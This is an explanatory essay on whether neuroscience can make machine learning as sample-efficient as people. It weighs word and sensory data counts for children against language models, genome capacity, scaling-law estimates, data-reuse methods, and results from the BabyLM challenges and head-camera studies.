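# What Brains Could Teach Machine Learning, and Where Humans Still Outperform AI

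## The proposal and the question

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current systems are artificial neural networks, mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare a parameter, loosely, to a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. The best-known networks are language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. They read text as tokens, units that average somewhat less than a word in length.

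People learn from much less data than AI systems do. A child learns to talk from a small fraction of the words that go into a language model, and an adult can usually play a new card game passably after a few hands. Sample efficiency is the term for how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Many neuroscientists, and some of the people who build AI, have proposed that machines could close the gap if their designers better understood how brains learn and draw conclusions from incomplete information.

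The proposal also bears on the question of which human strengths will last as AI improves. The usual candidates are learning from few examples, creativity and intuition. If engineers can copy the methods behind these strengths, or match them with more data and computation, the human advantage is temporary.

### Regularities, priors and evidence

Statistical learning means extracting regularities from experience without anyone pointing them out. In the standard demonstration, from 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented three-syllable words, in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the best guess at the next syllable was right one time in three. Afterwards the infants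 listened longer to strings of syllables that straddled a word boundary than to the words. They had apparently found the boundaries only from how often one syllable followed another.

A language model picks up regularities of the same general kind during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and much else through these small adjustments.

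Frequencies are of little help, though, to a learner who has seen only one or two cases. What it concludes then depends mostly on what it assumed beforehand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives the correct way to combine the two:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(data)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, which is what the learner assumes or knows about a task before it sees any data from it. P(data | hypothesis) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(data) makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

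Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each draw marbles from a bag they cannot see into, putting every marble back. Ana has handled many such bags and knows that most hold a single colour. She gives a probability of 45% to all blue, 45% to all white and 10% to an even mixture. Then she draws a blue marble, which rules out the all-white bag. An all-blue bag always gives a blue marble, so it keeps its full weight of 0.45. A mixed bag gives one half the time, so its weight falls to 0.05. The probability that the bag is all blue is now 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%, and the probability that Ana's next marble will be blue is 95%.

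Ben has never seen these bags and treats every proportion of blue, from none to all, as equally likely. After one blue marble he puts the chance of another at two thirds, after two at three quarters, and after n in a row at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). He needs eighteen blue marbles in a row to reach the confidence Ana had after one.

If the bag is in fact three-quarters blue, Ana will soon see both colours, conclude that the bag holds an even mixture, and go on predicting blue half the time however many marbles she draws, because her prior ruled out a three-quarters-blue bag. Ben's estimate will approach 75%. A strong prior improves sample efficiency in the situations it fits but causes lasting errors in those it does not.

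Human perception and movement follow this pattern fairly closely. In a 2004 experiment by Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert, people reached for a target without seeing their hand, guided by a cursor that represented it. The experimenters shifted the cursor sideways by an amount that varied between reaches and averaged one centimetre. They showed it only briefly, halfway through the movement, sometimes sharp and sometimes blurred. After long practice, people's corrections fell between the shift they had glimpsed and the average shift, and were closer to the average when the cursor was blurred. Bayes' rule prescribes combining current evidence with prior experience in this way, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the two are equally uncertain and the cursor seems to be two centimetres off, the best estimate is one and a half centimetres.

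Results like this one describe behaviour but don't show how neurons arrive at the answer. A network that had simply learned a good habit from a thousand practice reaches would behave in much the same way.

They also leave open where priors come from. Some come from earlier learning, like Ana's, and others are inherited. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour owes little to clever learning algorithms, since many animals can do much of what they need at or soon after birth. In his view, these abilities evolved, and animals inherit them through a genome that encodes rules for wiring a brain. The human genome can't specify every synapse individually, because it would fit in under a gigabyte of computer memory and the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. If Zador is right, an engineer who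 finds the brain's learning rule may still lack most of what makes brains quick to learn.

### Learning in the parameters and learning in context

Pretraining changes a model's parameters, but language models can also adapt to a task using material in their current input, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user can give a model a few invented words with their meanings, ask for a sentence that uses them, and get a sensible one back. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, made in-context learning widely known. The adaptation lasts only while the material stays in the model's input.

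Large language models have two time scales, a long and expensive pretraining and a fast phase of use that doesn't change the parameters. Biological learning has no such sharp division. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which came out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, describes its time scales as ranging from seconds for getting used to a sensation to hours for adapting a movement, years for lifelong learning, and millennia for evolution.

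In-context learning complicates any claim about sample efficiency, because the figure depends on where the counting starts. A model that masters a new notation from three examples looks very efficient if only those three count, but very inefficient if the trillions of tokens it saw earlier count too. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues made the connection to Bayes' rule explicit in 2021. They argued that pretraining gives the model a prior over kinds of document, and that the model uses the examples in its input to infer which kind it has been given. They proved this for artificial text generated by simple random processes, so it is a useful idealisation of real language models. On this account, the model is like Ana after she has seen a great many bags. An adult who learns a card game in an evening also draws on decades of other games, so a fair comparison has to count earlier experience for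 both or for neither.

### Data efficiency and energy efficiency

Admirers of the brain often praise its data efficiency and its energy efficiency together. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a small model by current standards, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, some 370 times as much. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the brain's advantage in learning and adaptation at orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since a company can train a model once and run many copies, while every person has to grow and educate a brain from the beginning.

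Energy efficiency can improve without data efficiency, and vice versa. A chip that did the same arithmetic with a tenth of the electricity would make training cheaper, but the model would still need the same number of tokens. A learner can also use more energy to learn from less data, by going over each experience many times or by practising in imagination.

Researchers accordingly draw different remedies from biology. Fellous and colleagues attribute part of language models' power consumption to their being simulated on digital computers, whereas a brain computes directly in its physical material. They point to analogue chips as a way to do the same in silicon. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, start from the electricity and water that data centres consume. Toyoizumi and colleagues look at architecture,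 signalling and learning algorithms, and note that, oddly, the brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and effort. They suggest that useful background work during rest may reduce what the brain needs when it is busy. Only the part of this research on learning algorithms has much to do with how many examples a learner needs.

### From the first artificial neuron to NeuroAI

The idea of borrowing from the brain is as old as the field. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts came up with the artificial neural network in 1943 while trying to describe the nervous system. They treated each neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such devices could do simple calculations.

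Later borrowings from neuroscience were just as loose. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to patterns of light in a small patch of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima built on their work around 1980 with the neocognitron, the ancestor of the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, in effect treating all the receptive fields in a layer as shifted copies of one another. But many of the receptive fields Hubel and Wiesel found were lopsided, and the fields ranged in width from four to ten degrees of the visual field. The simplification worked anyway because it gave the network a good prior. A cat looks much the same anywhere in a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate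 detector for each position.

Other methods have similar origins. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal, grew partly out of psychologists' studies of animal conditioning. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, lists the combination of reinforcement learning and deep neural networks as a neuro-inspired algorithm. It also lists dropout, which was inspired by the occasional misfiring of real neurons. Dropout switches off artificial neurons at random during training so that the network does not depend too closely on the particular examples it has seen.

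By 2017 neural networks had become the dominant method in AI, and the case for going back to the brain needed restating. Demis Hassabis, who had trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, restated it that year in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, written with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones. If a technique that engineers had invented turned out to exist in the brain as well, that was a reason to think it belonged in a general intelligence and to keep working on it. They were interested in the brain's goals and algorithms, not in copying its biological detail, and they named efficient learning, transfer of knowledge between tasks, and planning among the abilities that machines still lacked.

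Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman drew more on psychology than on neuroscience. Their *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, start from intuitive theories of physics and of other minds, and compose new concepts from old parts. One of their test cases was handwriting, because a person who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise other examples of it and write one. In an experiment that Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov published in 2015, people saw one example of a character and had to find its match among twenty candidates. They chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. A program that represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes, with priors about strokes learned from other alphabets, was wrong 3.3% of the time, and a standard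 convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time. The stroke program matched human sample efficiency without imitating neurons. It did so because of its prior, which suited handwriting but would have been useless for recognising faces.

In the third and broadest statement of the case, *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and 26 co-authors called for investment in basic research where neuroscience and AI meet, and for a new test of progress. Their "embodied Turing test" would measure whether an artificial animal can deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. They reasoned that language and board games are late additions to abilities that evolution spent more than 500 million years refining, and that AI had skipped those older abilities. They also thought fewer ideas were passing from neuroscience to AI, with much of machine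 learning still building on findings about the brain that were decades old. An earlier draft started an argument on the forum LessWrong, under the post *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*. One commenter objected that 27 people holding a view did not refute the claim that it was losing popularity, and another replied that the 27 included Meta's chief AI scientist and senior staff at DeepMind.

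Fellous and colleagues have since extended the argument to language models. They ask what engineers could learn from infants, who learn language efficiently from limited data that combines sound, sight and social contact, and whether a model should start with built-in notions of space, time and quantity. They also hypothesize that a general intelligence needs a body, on the grounds that every agreed example has had one. This argument is weak because until recently there was nothing without a body to test it on.

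### What modern AI owes the brain

Much of this history supports a reading less flattering to neuroscience, in which it supplied the early ideas and engineering did the rest. The obvious example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the other tokens in the input and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. Its designers called this operation attention, and earlier work on attention in neural networks took some loose inspiration from the brain. But the transformer's appeal was that it ran fast on parallel hardware and improved steadily with more data.

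Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised the point in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that built in human knowledge about the task. This counts against strong hand-made priors of the kind that Lake and colleagues favoured, but less so against a better general learning rule, which neuroscience might also provide.

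In October 2026, Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, tried to measure how much AI owes to neuroscience. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*, published in The Transmitter, he wrote that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". His evidence was a citation analysis, which uses the references in scientific papers to trace which work draws on which. He found that the connection between the two fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. This suggests that AI researchers who cite neuroscience often cite its older ideas, which fits the complaint that Zador and his co-authors had made. Duarte still considers the brain the only known system with intelligence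 in the full, general sense, and he wants the connection between the fields to be broader.

Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argue against the gloomier reading. One holds that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and proposes tracing it through the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis, for example, is a neuroscientist who runs an AI laboratory, and the way of thinking he brings to it may never appear in a reference list. The other commentary cites the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers, and points to design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. In a field growing this fast, however, the number of such papers can rise while their share falls. If 100 papers out of 1,000 drew on neuroscience in one year and 500 out of 50,000 did so some years later, the number would have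 risen fivefold while the share fell from 10% to 1%. The parallels show influence only where someone had the brain in mind at the time. Engineers and evolution may reach the same solution separately, which Hassabis and his co-authors would have counted as validation.

AI's contributions to neuroscience are easier to see than neuroscience's contributions to AI. Many leading models of the visual cortex are based on artificial neural networks, and neuroscientists now train large networks on recordings of brain activity, with results that partly generalise across species and brain regions. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist and one of Zador's co-authors in 2023, has seen the exchange from both fields during almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. According to the summary of his interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026),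 AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have secrets to offer AI in the long term. This position is more modest than the 2023 manifesto's, and harder to refute because it sets no date.

### Two meanings of a human edge

Claims that people still have an edge over AI can mean two things. The simpler is absolute advantage, which means being better at a task. A test can settle who has it, at least for the task tested. Sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience, does not guarantee it. Human players have far better sample efficiency at Go than DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, but they play far worse. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need more than 500 years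 to play that many.

A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another would. Economists trace the idea to David Ricardo in 1817. It is possible to have a comparative advantage in a task while being worse at it. Suppose that in an hour a person can write either one plan or two reports, and an AI system can write either ten plans or a hundred reports. The person gives up two reports to write a plan and the AI system gives up ten, so the person has the comparative advantage in plans even though the AI system writes them faster.

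| | Plans in an hour | Reports in an hour | What one plan costs | What one report costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 reports | half a plan |
| AI system | 10 | 100 | 10 reports | a tenth of a plan |

The AI system is ten times better than the person at writing plans and fifty times better at writing reports. But it could produce ten reports in the six minutes it takes to write a plan, while the person could produce only two reports in the time they take to write one. So the person has the comparative advantage in plans. If the person spends an hour writing one plan instead of two reports, and the AI system writes one fewer plan and uses the six minutes for reports, the number of plans stays the same and there are eight more reports.

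The gain depends on the AI system's time being scarce. If anyone could start another copy at negligible cost, the six minutes would be worth almost nothing, and so would the person's help. Whenever the ratios in such a table differ, each side has a comparative advantage in something, however unequal their abilities, but having one does not guarantee a living wage. A benchmark in which people outscore a model is evidence only about absolute advantage, because working out who has the comparative advantage also requires knowing what else the person and the machine could have done with the hour.

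## Learning language from a child's supply of words

Language offers the easiest comparison of sample efficiency between people and machines, because researchers can count the words each receives. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) took a million words a month as a rough upper bound on the speech around a child. At that rate, a child hears at most 60 million words by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. A child in a home where adults talk much less may hear only 100,000 words a month, or six million by the age of five, and can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

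Companies mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, but the makers of some downloadable models publish it. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Forty trillion tokens are roughly 30 trillion English words, 150,000 times as many as a person hears while growing up. The ratio is about 75,000 for the keen reader and about a million for a twenty-year-old from a quiet home. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* calculated that a baby would have to hear about 2,000 words a second, day and night, to reach a trillion by the age of thirteen. Reaching 30 trillion would require over 70,000 a second.

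Much of that text teaches a model things no child learns, such as case law, programming languages and the grammar of dozens of human languages. A fairer test is what a model can do after reading only as much as a person. When Frank was writing, such a model produced incoherent text at best and could not learn in context. One reason may be that in-context learning relies on induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is more than most people encounter in a lifetime.

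Frank suggested three explanations for the gap, any or all of which could be right. Children may have a head start from evolution, they connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn in conversation with people who adapt to them. He also warned that researchers tend to give models harder tests and less help than they give children.

### What the senses add

Sensory data might make up for the missing words, and most of it is visual. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1,150 terabytes. He put a language model's training text at ten trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model.

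Measurements of the retina considerably lower the estimate of how much data a child receives. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and estimated from the results that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. It has about a million fibres, so each carries about ten bits a second, not ten bytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene. If the second eye adds a fifth to what the first one sends, a four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes, and a twelve-year-old about 300. Today's 40 trillion training tokens take up 80 terabytes, so the four-year-old has received about as much data as the model, and the twelve-year-old nearly four times as much.

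These totals depend on how one treats repetition. Good compression could shrink the text to about a quarter of its size, which would raise the twelve-year-old's lead to a factor of fifteen. But a child's visual data would shrink too, probably by much more, because a living room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, counts in tokens instead. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses by adulthood. By that count, a frontier model still gets roughly a hundred to several thousand times more. A full comparison would also have to count the images that many frontier models train on.

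The abilities of blind people are better evidence than any of these totals. Vision probably supplies more than 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, so a person blind from birth would receive less than 1% of the usual amount. Yet blind children learn language largely without difficulty, as *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) points out, although some research links sight to faster learning. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms might work, both conclude that the quantity of sensory data can't explain human intelligence.

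Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent for it. This argument is less convincing, because signers express ideas about as fast as speakers do, and a deaf child in a signing family has plenty of language to learn from. Deaf children who get no accessible language in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar. Children can apparently learn language without sight or hearing, as long as they have other people's language to learn from. Blind children and deaf children also handle objects, move about and see or feel the results, so their success doesn't show whether having a body matters.

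### What a genome can hold

Another possibility is that evolution did most of the training in advance, and that a newborn's brain resembles a pretrained model. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Patel argues that this is far too little to store a pretrained model. He estimates that a frontier model has about five trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up ten terabytes, over 13,000 times the size of the genome. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce.

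The calculation rules out an inherited copy of a trained network. We can infer much less from it about how much learning data a genome could save, because a short rule can be a strong prior. The rule that makes a convolutional network use the same detector everywhere in an image takes only a few lines of code, and Ana's knowledge of marble bags fits into a sentence. A small part of the genome's 750 megabytes could hold a great many such rules. Evolution may therefore explain a large part of the gap, if it mostly supplied compact rules for building and teaching a brain.

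Patel also objects that if pretraining only makes up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as an educated adult. He thinks it plainly doesn't. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. In-context learning is a fast but temporary exception, so his objection holds for skills that developers have to train into the parameters.

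### How much data a larger model would save

The brain is also bigger than any current model. If a synapse counts as one parameter, it is twenty times the size that Patel estimates for a frontier model. Larger models learn more from each token, and a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, gives an idea of how much more. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this one:

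L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. These two terms are added together, so adding parameters cannot reduce the third.

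Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A model is compute-optimal if no other way of dividing the same number of operations between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. Suppose its designer makes it 1% larger and pays for that with 1% less data. If a is 0.34 and b is 0.28, the second term falls by about 0.34% of its size and the third rises by about 0.28% of its size. At the optimum the two changes cancel:

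a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The second term is therefore b/a times the third. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The second term vanishes, and the third can grow until it equals the old sum of both, which was (1 + b/a) times its former size. Solving for D shows that the same loss now requires less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The factor does not depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for models of every size. With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

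The published exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse. The reported margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake. With the corrected exponents, even unlimited parameters reduce the training data needed by a factor of only about seven.

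| Exponents | a | b | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5 times | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 4.1 times | 7.1 times |

A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need about a quarter of the data, but the gap in words between models and children is a factor of 75,000 or more. Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve.

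The brain is far outside the range the formula was fitted to, though. Someone who has heard 200 million words has about two words for every million synapses, while a compute-optimal model gets around twenty tokens for each parameter. The runs closest to the brain's proportions had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five such runs out of their main fit as outliers because the formula described them poorly. Some of the large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than other models that used similar amounts of computation. With the usual training methods, a huge network with little data does even worse than the formula implies, so the brain must be training its synapses in some other way.

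### Getting more from the same text

The formula also treats every token as new, although a model can read the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fell off quickly. Until recently developers had little reason to look further, because new text was easy to get, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the computation companies use for pretraining grows fourfold.

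Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With standard settings, more passes through the text or more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it began to memorise the text. They countered this with weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero, and found that it worked best at up to thirty times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model. They estimate that the combined recipe, taken to its limit, needs 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard one did with 73 billion.

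Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with only 100 million tokens, an amount within a child's range. They saved a copy of the model after every second pass through the text, trained most new copies partly to imitate the one before, and combined the predictions of all the copies using weights chosen on separate text. After 960 passes, the combined system performed as well as an ordinary baseline trained on 12.9 times as much data. This suggests that the limit of seven or eight in the scaling law comes from one way of training, not from neural networks in general. Still, the system answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, where guessing would get about 25%.

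Those 960 passes add up to 96 billion tokens of reading. Byrnes thinks such methods are useful to engineers but irrelevant to a comparison with people. Someone going over a memory isn't paying attention to anything new, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it. This is a fair objection to counting only the distinct words on the machine's side. It is weaker for sleep, when the brain also replays experiences and has little else to attend to.

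A model can also write new training text for itself. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first finds pairs of similar documents in the training set, then trains a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. That model uses documents from across the training set as prompts to write new ones, which keep an idea from the original but express it differently. The main model then trains on the old and new text together. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) stresses that the writing model learns only from the same training set, so no knowledge comes from a stronger model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method beat training on repeated real text and gave a significant fraction of the improvement from having twenty times as much real text.

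Other researchers have tried to give models a prior using data that contain no language. In 2026 a team led by Lee first trained models on cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. Each grid followed a different hidden rule, so a model had to work out the rule from earlier states to predict the next one. After further training on ordinary text, these models predicted it up to about 6% better, by a standard measure, than models trained without the grids.

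Stern and colleagues reproduced most of this gain, but it disappeared when they chose better random starting values for the network. They tried four kinds of preliminary training, including nested brackets and computer code, and none beat natural text with the same amount of computation. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them repeatedly worked better than any of the synthetic data. The grids and brackets did help when added to 50 or 100 million tokens of text with extra computation, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data once they started on language. A little abstract practice may therefore give a small but useful prior to a learner with a child's supply of words.

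### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023 an annual competition called BabyLM has tested such ideas under common rules. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The larger limit comes from an estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. The organisers supply a collection of transcribed speech to children, other conversation, subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles, but entrants may now use their own collection instead. In the main grammar test, BLiMP, a model must assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". Other tests cover understanding, world knowledge and keeping track of objects.

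Entries that changed the network or its training task have usually won. A variant of LTG-BERT, a network designed for small amounts of text, won in 2023. In 2024 GPT-BERT won both text tracks by combining two tasks, predicting the next word and filling in words hidden at random. The organisers also found that year that entries using more computation did better. They then limited models to about ten passes over the text, partly because children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times and partly to give small research groups a chance. Under that limit, Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong link between computation and scores in the text tracks.

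| 2025 entry | Words allowed | Language tasks | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, organisers' version | 100 million | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Simple-Diffusion, Strict winner on language tasks | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| BLM, Interaction winner | 100 million, with a teacher | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, organisers' version | 10 million | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, Strict-Small winner on language tasks | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |

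Simple-Diffusion learned to restore hidden words, and AMLM-Hard-Decay focused on hiding the words that were hardest for it to predict. The measures in the last column include whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry matched the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. Training that baseline on ten times more text raised its score on the language tasks by only about six points.

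These small models come closest to large ones on grammar. On BLiMP, some of the 2025 entries were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. They scored below both Llama and people on the tests of understanding, and little better than the 50% expected from guessing on the test of world knowledge. The organisers also had to train the models further for each understanding task, because training on so little text didn't produce robust in-context learning.

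Curriculum learning, in which a model starts with simple text and moves on to harder text, has been popular with entrants but mostly disappointing. It copies the way schools teach reading, but babies overhear a great deal of adult conversation. Cultures also differ widely in how much adults talk to babies, with little effect on how fast the children learn. In one exception from 2024, described in The Transmitter, Suchir Salhan and colleagues kept the order of the text the same but changed which words the model had to fill in, starting with nouns and verbs and adding other kinds of words later. This improved results in several languages. It may work because babies who hear a complicated sentence can still learn from the few words they know.

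The 2025 competition added an Interaction track to test whether conversation helps. A student model could write up to 100 million words and get responses from a larger teacher model. The teacher could correct or score the student's text but not reveal its own probabilities. In the winning entry, BLM, the student completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made higher-scoring completions more likely. BLM only just beat the organisers' own version. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report that no entry in the Interaction track did better than the models in the Strict track, and that none of the entries trained on pictures and text beat their baselines.

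This is weak evidence against Frank's second and third explanations. Only four participants entered the Interaction track, and only one entered the track with pictures, where copyright rules required entrants to use ready-made image data. Scoring a story out of ten is also a poor substitute for a parent who notices what the child is looking at and names it.

For 2026 the organisers merged both tracks into the text-only ones and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores on the leaderboard in May were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese, so models can learn grammar from little text in Dutch and Chinese as well as in English. A separate Chinese competition drew 18 teams. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists among its leading approaches one that took account of the Chinese writing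 system and one that used a curriculum, despite that method's poor record.

An AI system produced the model that led the 10-million-word leaderboard in September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, built at Zhejiang University, read the literature, ran experiments and designed the model. In ordinary training, a model can often guess a hidden word from its neighbours without looking further back. If a story says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, the model may still associate the key with the drawer. Qiushi Engine addressed this weakness by hiding more of the nearby words, which forces the model to use the earlier sentence. Its model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, just ahead of the best rival team's 41.80.

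The separate scores are more informative than that average. The leading entries scored 67% to 73% on grammar. On questions about where objects had ended up, they scored 17% to 29%; in the previous year's version of that test, guessing among five answers would have given 20%. On everyday physical common sense, they scored 36% to 41%, when guessing would have given 37.5%. Ten million words are apparently enough to learn a good deal of grammar, but these models learned very little else from them.

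### Learning words from one child's camera

Head-mounted cameras offer a more direct test of learning from sight and speech together. Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake published the best-known attempt in *Science* in 2024. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore now and then between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. Their network learned to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words spoken around that moment, and different codes to mismatched frames and words. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the correct picture about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web scored about 67%.

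So an ordinary learning method can link words to things from a fraction of one child's experience, without any inborn knowledge specific to language. But the test covered only 22 words and used pictures from the same child's video. Accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures of isolated objects from other sources. The network also had written transcripts, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

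Later in 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released BabyView, 493 hours of sharper video recorded from children between six months and five years old. Networks they trained on it improved in both language and vision as the amount of video grew. But they did less well than networks trained on data that people had selected and cleaned, especially in vision. A child's view of the world is therefore not an unusually good training set for current methods, and the child's advantage must lie largely in what the child does with it.

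### Is something missing from current algorithms?

Patel takes the gap as a sign that current methods learn inefficiently. He doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress in AI to more and better data. As evidence, he notes that rivals quickly catch up with the leading laboratories. Rivals can collect training data from a public model's answers, but those answers don't reveal the laboratory's training tricks, so he infers that the data matter more.

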